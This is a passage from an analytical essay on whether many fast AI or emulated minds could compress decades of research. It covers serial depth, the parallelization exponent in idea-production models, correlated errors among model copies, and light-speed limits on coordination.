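Age is a more serious difficulty, because the fast mind would live through 1,500 subjective years and Hanson expects an em to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries. A series of minds would have to do the work, and each would begin by learning what its predecessors had found. Switching between tasks also takes time. A mind can switch less often by staying with one subject for months, unless the research itself keeps moving between fields, as when a theorist and an experimenter respond to each other every few days.

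A small group of fast minds avoids most of these problems. Ten copies running at a hundred times human speed could each learn ten specialities in half a year, and together they could finish the project in 1.5 to 1.6 years, about the same as the single mind. Each copy would live through about 150 subjective years, which is within the span Hanson allows.

### Problems that resist division

Computer scientists have studied for decades which problems many processors can share. Sandberg gives addition as an easy case. Processors add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on until one number remains. A million numbers take 20 rounds this way, while a single processor needs almost a million additions in a row. But to calculate the paths of three bodies that attract one another, a computer has to work out each position from the ones before it. *hardware hedging*, a commentary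 on AI hardware, claims that most important problems in scientific computing are highly serial and that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the exception.

Some problems that look serial can be divided among people working at the same time. Suppose a list records the payments into and out of a bank account that starts empty, and someone wants to know the highest balance it ever reached. Each balance depends on the one before, but Westrick's notes include a version of this problem with a parallel solution. Two people each take half of the list. Each works out the total change over their half and the highest balance within it, as if that half had started from zero. The highest balance overall is whichever is larger, the first half's highest balance or the first half's total change plus the second half's highest balance.

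If the payments are 1, −2, 0, 3 in the first half and −1, 0, 2, −3 in the second, the first person reports a highest balance of 2 and a total of 2. The second reports a highest balance of 1. The highest balance overall is therefore 2 + 1 = 3. Each person can split their half again in the same way, so a list of a million payments takes about 20 rounds.

Each person did slightly more work than the question seemed to require, so the second could start before the first had finished. Serial depth therefore depends partly on method, and a long chain in a research plan may be a sign that the researcher hasn't found a better plan. Sandberg also mentions getting around a problem's theoretical limits by approximating or by "cheating" on the cases that matter.

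For some problems, however, computer scientists suspect that no such trick exists. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In many easy puzzles, a solver can fill in many of the blanks independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so more solvers would not help. Formally, a problem is parallel if, as it grows, the number of sequential steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of its size, while the number of processors grows no faster than some power of its size. Otherwise, it is inherently serial.

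Working out the output of an electronic circuit from its logic gates and inputs is the standard example of a problem that seems inherently serial. The obvious way is to go through the gates in order, since each depends on the outputs of earlier ones. Any problem that one processor can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, translates into a problem of this kind. A fast parallel method for circuits would therefore give a fast parallel method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

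Liu and colleagues assume that there isn't one, as most computer scientists do. They then prove two new results. The first is that in certain artificial decision problems, where an agent has to choose a series of actions, any strategy that comes close to the best one is inherently serial. The second concerns diffusion models, the systems behind many image generators, which turn random noise into a picture over many rounds. If the network inside such a model has a fixed number of layers and the output has a fixed size, the model can't solve an inherently serial problem, even with infinitely many rounds.

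Liu and colleagues' broader claims are conjectures. They propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting certain grid patterns called cellular automata, predicting the motion of many bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. They have good reasons in each case. Physicists have shown, for instance, that colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation, so a general method for predicting billiard balls would also have to predict the result of any computation. For mathematics, they point out that even school word problems break down into small calculations that feed into one another like the gates of a circuit. But the abstract of the paper, as presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, still counted mathematical reasoning among the inherently serial problems without calling this a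 conjecture.

They also cite an experiment in which a simulated humanoid learned to move. A neural network with eight layers did better than one with four layers that were each sixteen times as wide. In another experiment, language models answered mathematical questions more accurately with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among several short ones, even though both methods produced the same amount of text. But voting makes poor use of many minds, because the short attempts can't build on one another, whereas members of a research group can read each other's results before they finish their own.

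None of this gives the serial depth of an actual research project. The theory describes how the number of steps grows in the worst case as a problem gets larger, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases may be easier to divide or have good enough approximate answers. They also set aside problems that take more than polynomial time, where the amount of computation matters more than its order. Searching for a proof, or for a molecule with the right properties, may be such a problem, in which case a thousand searchers can try a thousand candidates at once.

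### How deep is real research?

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh is mainly "serial causal depth". Somebody had to discover electricity before anyone could invent the transistor, and nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also cites the chip maker Intel, which was spending about 17 percent of its sales on research and could have afforded to double its research staff, but had not done so to bring out new chips twice as fast. He concludes that Intel expected its largest future gains to come from discoveries that build on current ones.

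That doesn't follow, because doubling the staff might have brought new chips out a third sooner and still have cost more than it earned. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, offered another explanation, that Intel may have been waiting to build on other organisations' discoveries.

Yudkowsky argues similarly that in science as a whole, "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". He estimates that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though there were many more scientists in the later period, but he admits that he is judging most fields from a great distance. He considers several explanations, which have different consequences for fast minds. If each discovery depends on earlier ones, extra copies would achieve little but extra speed would help a great deal. If problems have been getting harder as fast as science has grown,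 extra copies and extra speed would both produce less than a simple count of researcher-years suggests. Yudkowsky thinks the most likely causes are faults in how people organise science, which a machine might not share.

Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), has argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding more of them doesn't speed up progress in proportion. This could be because only, say, five steps in the field are ready to be worked on at any one time, so a sixth researcher or a copy of an existing one would have nothing useful to do. It could also be because hundreds of steps are ready but only five people are able to do them, in which case copies of any of the five would help enormously. Observers can't tell which explanation is right just from seeing that new recruits add little.

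Other people expect research networks to be wide, with several routes to most goals, so that a large enough team can get around any slow step. Suppose the longest chain in the thousand-year project includes a five-year step, and that fifty people could reach the same result in one year by a less efficient method. Using that method adds 45 researcher-years to the total work and, if the other chains are short enough, cuts the serial depth by four years. A thousand people would then finish in six or seven years instead of ten or eleven. A single fast mind would have no reason to use the method, which would only add to its work.

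When people have already done a piece of research, the time they took limits how long its longest chain of thought can have been. If a field took thirty years to get from one point to another, no chain of thought in between can have taken more than about thirty years at human speed. A mind at 520 times human speed could therefore get through the longest chain in three weeks, and enough copies at somewhat higher speeds could do all the work except the experiments in the same time. This limit does not apply to problems that people have not yet solved.

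The real depth may be much smaller, because most of a researcher's calendar time doesn't go into the chain. In a footnote, Yudkowsky guesses that the thinking that separated his 2013 views from his 1997 views would come to about twenty days if put in sequence. At that ratio, forty years of a field's history would contain a chain of fifty days. This is one man's guess about his own opinions, but it shows how much calendar time and the length of the chain could differ. A shallow chain would make the thought experiment more plausible, since even fairly slow copies could finish quickly if there were enough of them.

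Historians could try to measure depth by taking a finished project, working out which results each step needed, and adding up the thinking time along the longest chain. Citations would be a poor substitute because researchers cite many papers they could have done without. Sudden increases in funding offer another test. If a field doubles its staff and the results hardly come any sooner, the network may be narrow. But new staff also need training, and experiments may take as long as before, so the test works best in fields that need little equipment and can hire people who are already trained.

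AI agents allow a cleaner experiment because the experimenter can change the number of workers without changing their ability. In recent evaluations of language models, each doubling of the amount of text an agent may write in sequence adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate across a set of tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, seeks to explain this trend. They found that a longer run is not equivalent to several separate runs, because the amount of text an agent needs to complete a given task varies little between attempts. If ten agents each had a tenth of the text, usually all of them would run out before finishing.

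However, these agents did not work as a team. A direct test would be to give a group of agents a research problem with many steps, let them share results, and vary the number of agents while keeping their speed the same. The number beyond which adding agents no longer produced the answer sooner would roughly equal *W*/*D*, unless coordination overhead had stopped the gains first.

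## What extra copies add

Doubling a laboratory's staff does not guarantee twice the output. A factory with twice the workers, machines and land can at least do the same things twice, but two research teams may write the same paper, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Trammell (2026) concludes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful things at the same time and someone can put the results together.

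People often duplicate each other's work even when they would gain by avoiding it. Rival firms, for example, regularly apply for patents on the same invention at nearly the same time. *Coordination frictions and economic growth* (Gabrovski, 2023) models an economy in which firms choose from a limited number of innovation projects without consulting one another. As a result, the economy misses some innovations and grows more slowly.

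A simpler example shows how quickly the waste can build up. Suppose a field has a hundred equally good projects, and each researcher picks one at random and completes it. On average, *N* researchers complete

$$100 \times \left(1 - 0.99^N\right)$$

different projects. Ten researchers complete 9.6 and twenty complete 18.2, so doubling the staff nearly doubles the output. But a hundred researchers complete only 63, two hundred complete 87, and four hundred complete 98. Copies of one mind could do much worse than this if they all reasoned their way to the same favourite project. They could also do much better by working from a shared list, in which case a hundred copies would complete all hundred projects. Even then, the next copy would have nothing to do.

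### The parallelization exponent

Economists usually sum up these losses in a single number. The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. In the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use, it is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}.$$

*A* is the level of technology, *I* is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. The parallelization exponent, *λ*, is normally between 0 and 1. Multiplying the number of researchers by *N* multiplies the rate of progress by *N* to the power *λ*, so doubling the researchers doubles the rate if *λ* is 1 and has no effect if *λ* is 0.

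For fast copies, speed enters the equation differently from numbers. In one calendar year the copies live through *s* subjective years. If everything they depend on speeds up too, they make as much progress in each of those years as *N* copies at human speed would make in an ordinary one. Compared with one human researcher, their rate of progress is therefore

$$s \times N^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent applies only to *N*, because running everyone faster doesn't put more minds on the same problem at once. At *λ* = 0.4, having fifty times as many workers multiplies effective labor by about five, while running all the workers fifty times faster multiplies it by fifty.

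| *λ* | Twice as many copies count as | 50 times as many | 1,000 times as many | 1,000,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 2.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 16 | 250 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 15 | 126 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

At *λ* = 0.4, thirty copies running at thirty times human speed do 52 researcher-years of work in three weeks, but make only as much progress as one researcher would in 6.7 years. The exponent applies to the number of copies and not to their speed, so they progress 117 times as fast as one researcher. Raising the whole product of 900 to the power 0.4 would wrongly treat speed as extra copies, giving a rate of 15 and less than a year's progress.

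The formula also changes how an owner should divide a fixed amount of hardware. Suppose the hardware can run one mind at a thousand times human speed, or more copies at proportionally lower speeds. At *λ* = 0.4, the single mind makes progress at a rate of 1,000, compared with 251 for ten copies at a hundred times human speed and 16 for a thousand copies at human speed. In the earlier example of a project with a thousand researcher-years of work and a ten-year chain, an owner lost little by splitting the hardware among up to a hundred copies. That example assumed that the copies never duplicated one another's work and shared results without effort, and an exponent of 0.4 implies that they fall far short of this. An owner would then run one mind as fast as the hardware allows before adding copies.

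"Decades of research" usually means the work of a whole field, though, in which many people work in parallel. If the field has *M* human researchers, the copies outpace it by a factor of *s* × (*N*/*M*)^*λ*. Doing thirty years of the field's work in three weeks requires a factor of about 520. The next table gives the number of copies that would match a field of a thousand people.

| Speed-up factor | Copies needed if *λ* = 1 | If *λ* = 0.4 | If *λ* = 0.2 |
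|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17,000 | 1.3 million | 1.6 billion |
| 100 | 5,200 | 62,000 | 3.9 million |
| 520 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 520 | 200 | 39 |

A low exponent *λ* makes the task hopeless for slow copies but easier for very fast ones, because if most of the thousand people were adding little, a fast group can do without most of them. At a speed-up of 520 the exponent doesn't matter, since the copies replace the humans one for one. The disagreement over *λ* is therefore mostly about whether more copies can make up for a lack of speed.

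### How little the data settle

Published values of *λ* cover most of the range from 0 to 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from about two decades of earlier work. Kortum's 1993 study of patents in the United States gives 0.12 to 0.3. Porter and Stern compared OECD countries in 2000 and got values from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on how they set up the calculation. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour certain results. "Stepping on toes" is the economists' name for the effect, in which researchers get in one another's way.

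An average of 0.2 would mean that extra copies add little, but it may be too low for minds. Estimates tend to be higher when studies measure research by labour, which is closer to counting copies than spending is. Doubling a research budget doesn't buy twice as much research if it bids up salaries. Erdil and colleagues add that a bad measure of research can push the estimate down. For instance, a change in patent law may raise or lower the number of patents with no change in research, and an economist who uses patents to measure effort will conclude that effort hardly affects progress.

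Erdil and colleagues' own attempt to estimate *λ* shows how hard it is. They used US figures from 1948 to 2014, assembled by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, and research by spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of educated workers. The best fit gave a *λ* of 1.33, which would mean that researchers help one another so much that doubling their number more than doubles progress. But the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result, was 0.82. When Erdil and colleagues refitted their model a hundred times to test how stable it was, six of the fits gave a negative exponent, as if more researchers meant less progress, and they could not rule out a *λ* of 0.

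Research input and productivity grew together, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 yearly figures carry about as much information for separating the two exponents as three independent ones would. Over the period, research input grew by 5.15 percent a year and productivity by 1.41 percent. When both grow steadily, the equation determines only the ratio *λ*/*β*, which equals productivity growth divided by research input growth, or about 0.27. A *λ* of 1 with a *β* of 3.7 fits that ratio, and would mean that researchers combine perfectly but ideas become much harder to find. A *λ* of 0.2 with a *β* of 0.73 also fits, and would mean that researchers combine badly but ideas become harder to find only slowly.

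These two histories look the same but imply very different effects from suddenly adding many copies. If the research workforce became a thousand times larger overnight, progress would at first be a thousand times as fast under one and four times as fast under the other. The human research workforce has never grown that much that suddenly, so we have no such case to learn from.

Forecasts of AI progress still need a value for the diminishing returns to parallel labour. Many use something near 0.4, which some forecasters describe as a harsh assumption and others as a middle guess. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a forecast of what follows once AI automates AI research, complained that they saw no justification for its estimate and worried that the formal presentation would hide how crude such inputs were. That seems fair, since a reasonable person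 could defend any value from 0.2 to 0.8 for research as a whole, and the right one probably differs between fields.

### Why the formula fails at the extreme

It is also hard to believe that a single exponent holds for groups of every size. At *λ* = 0.4, a thousand researchers progress 2.5 times as fast as a hundred, which sounds plausible for a large laboratory. But the same exponent implies that the thousand progress only 16 times as fast as one person, which sounds far too low. In the example of the hundred projects, the exponent that fits a doubling is 0.93 from ten researchers to twenty, 0.45 from a hundred to two hundred, and 0.18 from two hundred to four hundred. An exponent measured on groups of one size is a poor guide to groups ten thousand times larger, and the figure of 1.3 million copies in the table above depends on that kind of guess.

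Trammell objects that the standard equation allows any rate of progress with enough researchers, as long as *λ* is above 0. In his example, engineers at a factory are trying to produce robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

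The formula implies that enough engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, whereas Trammell's point is that no number of them could. If doubling normally takes ten years, doing it in ten minutes means working about 526,000 times as fast. At *λ* = 0.4, that would take 200 trillion times as many engineers.

He attributes this to the tools of the day, which limit how many researchers can be useful at once. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at the same time instead of one after another on the real line. He calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that covers anything that helps people or machines divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. One of his examples is the AI company Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents, which lets one project use more computing power productively. The effective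 amount of research then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them together.

One simple way to write this is to let *P* be the largest number of copies that current tools can keep usefully busy. The rate of progress becomes

$$s \times \min(N, P)^{\lambda}.$$

If *P* is 10,000 and *λ* is 0.4, only 10,000 of a million copies at human speed contribute, and together they progress about 40 times as fast as one researcher. The old formula gives 250 times.

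Even with vast numbers of computers, AI researchers could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell imagines a model with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, each either 0 or 1. There are 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models of this kind. With today's storage technology, a device that held them all would be so big that light could have crossed only a tiny fraction of it since the Big Bang. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better after seeing earlier results, so the work still has serial depth.

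The ceiling can rise as technology improves. Trammell considers AI systems that improve their own algorithms, so that the same computers can run more and more AI researchers. Standard models treat this as explosive if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research that goes into it. He distinguishes three cases, according to how fast the ceiling rises:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the amount of research effort, the ceiling never gets in the way and the standard result holds.
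- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of growth, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

He doesn't say which case is most likely. He thinks technology has usually been held back more by a lack of researchers than by a lack of ways to use them together, which would explain why nobody has had much reason to measure the ceiling. He also expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, since new copies of an AI system can start with everything their colleagues know. Even if the ceiling is high, the number of copies could grow until it reached it.

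The original thought experiment lasts weeks rather than years, so the height of the ceiling at the start matters more than its long-run growth. But copies running at a thousand times human speed live through 57 subjective years in three weeks. They could use some of that time to write a better simulator or find a better way to divide up tasks, and so raise the ceiling before the three weeks are over. This would be much easier in mathematics or programming than in robotics, where better tools include machines that somebody has to build. The ceiling also applies to the number of copies, not their speed, so a group that has reached it can still progress faster if every member and every test runs faster.

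Having larger and smaller groups of AI agents work on the same problem would reveal serial depth. It could also locate the ceiling, the point at which extra agents stop helping. Trammell proposes a version in which the agents try to train a small language model more efficiently. Experimenters could repeat it with better coordination tools to see how far the ceiling moves.

### A thousand copies with one opinion

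Copies start without the differences in education, temperament and prejudice that human researchers have. This matters most when a group has to judge something it can't check.

Suppose *N* copies each estimate the melting point of a new alloy, and they take the average. Let each estimate have an error with variance *σ*², and let any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every copy makes the same error. The variance of the average is

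$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left[1 + (N-1)\rho\right].$$

The average of *n* independent estimates has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal shows that the *N* copies are worth

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With *ρ* = 0.1, ten copies count as 5.3 and a thousand count as 9.9. No number of copies can count as more than 1/*ρ*, which is ten. The reason is that averaging removes only the errors that differ from copy to copy. If all the copies learned the same wrong fact about alloys, a million of them will report it with great confidence.

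This formula doesn't apply when copies divide up a search. If a thousand copies each test a different compound, they have tested a thousand compounds, however alike their opinions are, because each result comes from a test rather than from averaging their opinions. The same is true of copies that check different cases in a proof or look for errors in different parts of a program. So *ρ* = 0.1 does not mean that a thousand copies do only ten researchers' worth of work.

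Sameness can still limit a search, because the copies have to think of the compounds first. Suppose one copy solves one percent of the problems of a certain kind. If every attempt has an independent one percent chance of success, a thousand copies will almost certainly solve any given problem. But if this mind is only capable of solving one problem in a hundred, a thousand copies will still solve only one in a hundred. One copy's success rate is not enough to determine which case applies.

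Language models offer some evidence on how alike copies are. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had one model write 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics in language processing. They discarded any idea whose text was too similar to an earlier one, which left about 200 per topic, or five percent. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested models on open-ended questions, including a request for a metaphor about time, which they gave to 25 models 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers likened time to a river or, less often, to a weaver.

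Language models also make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests and on screening job applications. On one set of questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had four options, so unrelated errors would match only a third of the time. Errors tended to be more alike between models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

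These were different models, and copies of a single model presumably have even more in common. Still, none of the three results gives a value of *ρ* to put into the formula. An agreement rate of 60 percent on wrong answers is not a correlation of 0.6, and writing metaphors about time is very different from doing research. The experiment on research ideas is the closest to the thought experiment, but its model is now more than two years old and its copies had no experience of their own to draw on. In July 2026, Trammell still thought that instances of current models were much less varied than a human team of the same size, and called this "a severe limitation". He suggested that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

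### Making the copies differ

The simplest remedy is to give the copies different tasks. A leader who assigns one copy to defend a theory, another to attack it and a third to ignore it will get more varied work than one who asks all three what they think. Copies that start from the same place also drift apart as they learn. At a thousand times human speed, a copy could spend ten subjective years in a new field in under four days, and a hundred copies could train in a hundred fields in the same time. For brain emulations, such training would be as good as a human education. Trammell similarly argues that because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, a team of AI copies could eventually be more varied than any human team, given enough investment in further training.

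Training copies separately adds only limited variety, because two copies with different doctorates still share a temperament and whatever mistakes they picked up before the split. An owner could also copy more than one person. Suppose the judgements of two copies of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, while those of two different people have a correlation of 0.1. A thousand copies of one person then count as two independent judges, while ten copies each of a hundred people count as nearly ten. A thousand different people would count as about the same, so a hundred originals provide almost all of the benefit of variety. The remaining correlation comes from people having gone to the same schools and read the same journals, and human science has it too.

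People who model automated research disagree about the related question of whether ten copies of one excellent researcher would do ten times her work. Those who think so compare copying with ordinary hiring. An employer who keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates because the pool of talent is limited, but the hundredth copy would be as good as the first. The copies would start without new ideas or training of their own, but capable people retrain and come up with new ideas all the time.

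Opponents accept this for a few duplicates but object to a company made up entirely of copies of one person, because every copy would have the same blind spots and none would notice them. They add that scientific progress often comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement between people who think differently, and rarely from one genius.

Copies of an excellent researcher should beat a mixed group of average ones when a test can show who is right, or when the task is a long list of known steps. But ten copies may do little better than one at deciding which problems deserve attention. Most research involves both kinds of work, so each side is partly right. The opponents' case is also weaker if the employer mixes copies of several excellent people, which could be done while giving up very little quality.

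The dispute affects how to read the published values of *λ*, because they all come from human research, where quality usually falls as numbers rise. Suppose that doubling a field lowers the average ability of its members by ten percent, so that its total ability rises by a factor of only 1.8. If economists observe an exponent of 0.4, doubling the field has raised progress by a factor of 1.32, and the exponent for researchers of constant ability would be 0.47. This higher figure would apply to copies. But new human recruits also bring knowledge and habits that the field lacked, and copies do not, so the human exponent could instead be too high for copies. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

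### Do larger fields advance faster?

The largest groups of researchers are whole scientific fields, some of which publish tens of thousands of papers a year. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) compared fields of different sizes using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field published more papers in a year, a greater share of its citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and its list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers were less likely to become highly cited or to displace earlier work.

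Chu and Evans suggest that the cause is a shortage of attention. Reviewers and readers with too many papers to read have no time to understand an unfamiliar idea, so they rely on well-known work. When many new ideas compete, none gains a following.

Their results do not show that large fields discover less. Citations measure what researchers pay attention to, and a field could make steady progress while its members keep citing the same classic papers out of habit. Large fields may also be older, with fewer fundamental questions left. Even if each paper matters less, a hundred thousand papers may contain more good ideas than ten thousand.

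If attention is the cause, running the researchers faster would not solve the problem. A mind at a thousand times human speed reads a thousand times as many papers in a year, but its colleagues also write a thousand times as many. At any speed *s*, each copy has to choose from about *N* times what one colleague writes. Unlike human scientists, though, copies don't compete for jobs and don't need to publish minor results to prove that they have been working. A group of copies that wrote down only what the others needed could be very large before it had the same problem.

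## How fast minds would communicate and coordinate

Copies that write down only what their colleagues need still have to send it, and very fast minds would notice the delay even if messages travelled at the speed of light. A mind running at a thousand times human speed experiences a second in one millisecond, during which light travels 300 kilometres. At a million times human speed, light travels only 300 metres per subjective second.

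Suppose a conversation feels natural as long as a reply can arrive within 0.2 subjective seconds. The signal has to make the trip twice in that time, so the greatest distance between two minds with a speed-up factor of *s* is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{30{,}000\ \text{kilometres}}{s}.$$

Light in empty space travels 30 kilometres in what feels like a tenth of a second to a mind running at a thousand times human speed, and 30 metres at a million times. Sandberg puts the speed of light in optical fibre at about 70 percent of its speed in empty space, which reduces the distances to 21 kilometres and 21 metres.

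The following table shows how long a mind waits for a reply if the fibre runs in a straight line and the other side answers immediately.

| Distance | Calendar time | At 1,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.1 microseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 kilometres | 0.19 milliseconds | 0.19 seconds | 3.2 minutes |
| 1,000 kilometres | 9.5 milliseconds | 9.5 seconds | 2.6 hours |
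| 20,000 kilometres (far side of the Earth) | 0.19 seconds | 3.2 minutes | 2.2 days |

A research group that wants to talk as people do around a table has to fit within these limits. At a thousand times human speed, it can spread across a city, so distance hardly restricts its size. At a million times, all its members have to fit into a ball 30 metres across, with a volume of about 14,000 cubic metres. Signal delay inside a single mind already limits each member to about a metre across, so the ball has room for thousands, but heat would be a problem long before it was full. Even if the hardware needed only a brain's 20 watts at human speed, and power rose in proportion to speed, each mind would draw 20 megawatts. A thousand of them would draw 20 gigawatts in a space the size of an office building.

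Minds that are further apart can still work together by sending written messages. In three weeks, two copies on opposite sides of the Earth have time for about 9.5 million rounds of message and reply, however fast they think. Few projects need that many exchanges in a row. But the copies lose an up-to-date view of each other's work. At a million times human speed, each one works for more than a subjective day before it hears of a change on the other side. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that as firms and cities of emulations grow, their fastest members will tend to slow down so they can talk easily with more of their colleagues.

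### Meetings with slower minds

For a mind running at a thousand times human speed, an hour's meeting with a human lasts 1,000 subjective hours, or about 42 days. Speaking at two and a half words a second, the human says one word every six or seven subjective minutes. For a mind at a million times human speed, the meeting lasts 114 subjective years.

The fast mind could run at human speed for the hour to avoid boredom, but its colleagues would still have done 42 days of work by the time it came back. It could instead send a slow copy of itself, which would need a thousandth of the processing power. It could also write to the human, but if the answer came the next day, the fast mind would have waited 2.7 subjective years.

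A human supervisor would also struggle to read everything a fast mind writes. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human, writing one 500-word page per subjective day, would produce a thousand pages per calendar day. A supervisor reading four words a second would need about 35 hours to get through one day's output.

Minds that talk to each other every day therefore have good reason to run at the same speed, and Hanson expects emulations to settle on a few standard speeds. If two emulations run at different speeds, the slower one can move to faster hardware for the length of a conversation, which a human can't do.

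### The fast boss

Hanson expects managers to run faster than their staff. If two tasks depend closely on each other, two emulations can do them and meet regularly, or one emulation at twice the speed can do both. The single emulation needs no meetings, but its skills fit each task less well and it loses time switching between them. Hanson thinks the single emulation is still the better choice where coordination is important enough, as in management or the design of a large program.

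In the Overcoming Bias post, he guesses that costs rise in proportion to speed until perhaps a million times human speed, and that the fastest possible emulation might reach a billion times. At speeds where costs are still proportional, he finds it tempting to have one very fast emulation fill the top thousand or more management jobs in a big organisation. All front-line managers would report directly to this boss, and would temporarily run at the boss's speed during their meetings.

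If every manager in a firm of 100,000 workers supervises ten people, the firm has 10,000 front-line managers and 1,111 managers above them, in four layers. One boss running at 1,111 times the staff's speed could do the work of all 1,111 upper managers for about the same hardware cost. News from the front line would reach the top in one step, with no one in between to shorten or distort it. An hour-long meeting held at the boss's speed would take a front-line manager away from the team for only 3.2 seconds.

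But the boss also does 1,111 weeks of work, or about 21 years, between weekly meetings. It would have to read up on each manager as if meeting a stranger. Hanson expects an emulation to stay flexible for about three subjective centuries. The boss would get through that in 14 weeks of the staff's time, and its successor would have to learn the whole organisation again.

The meetings also depend on hardware that can change a mind's speed without moving it to another machine. Hanson thinks brief increases in speed might be cheap if the hardware can absorb the extra heat, but that moving a mind could be costly. A human brain takes up at least 1.3 petabytes by the estimate used earlier for emulations. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second would take about 29 hours to move that much data, while the meeting would last three seconds.

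One of his reasons for expecting fast bosses is that the faster mind in a negotiation can out-think the other. This advantage also has little to do with output, since the gains go to the faster side. It may explain why leaders would want to be fast, but if both sides pay for more speed, they may be no better off than before. One reader of the post doubted that the hardware for an emulation would at first be cheaper than a human body. If it isn't, a boss at a thousand times human speed would cost more than a thousand human managers.

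For a research group, the idea is more promising on a smaller scale. A leader running at ten or twenty times the group's speed could read everyone's results and plan the next steps while the others were still writing up their work, and would still remember those results at the next meeting.

### The cost of talk

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Software engineers know the consequences from Brooks's law, Frederick Brooks's observation in the 1970s that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it, somebody has to divide the tasks again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

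Suppose each person in a group works 40 hours a week and spends just one minute of it with each colleague. The useful work left over, in full working weeks, is

$$n\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{2{,}400}\right).$$

A hundred people do 96 person-weeks of useful work each week, and a thousand do 584. The total peaks at about 600 with 1,200 people and then falls, so 2,000 people do only 334. Speeding everyone up doesn't change these proportions, because conversations still take the same amount of subjective time. A group running at a thousand times human speed does a thousand times as much useful work, and its output still peaks at 1,200 members.

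A hierarchy removes most of the pairs of people who need to communicate directly. If each person except the head reports to one manager, a thousand people need only 999 working relationships. But news has to pass through more people. With ten people under each manager, it may take six steps to get from one part of the organisation to another, and somebody has to summarise it at each step.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a theorem of information theory to show what summaries can cost. Let *Y* be the right answer to a question, *C* everything one mind has read and thought about it, and *M* a message based on *C*. Writing *I* for the information that one thing gives about another,

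$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M).$$

The message *M* can at most preserve what was in *C*, so a mind that makes full use of *C* can't do worse than one that sees only *M*. But real minds overlook things, so someone who has read ten thousand pages may answer less well than someone who has read a good two-page summary.

Written records also save time, because an author writes a result down once and colleagues look it up when they need it. Brooks also proposed organising programmers like a surgical team, in which a few specialists support one person who does the central work, so fewer people have to agree on the design. A single fast mind would suit the surgeon's role well.

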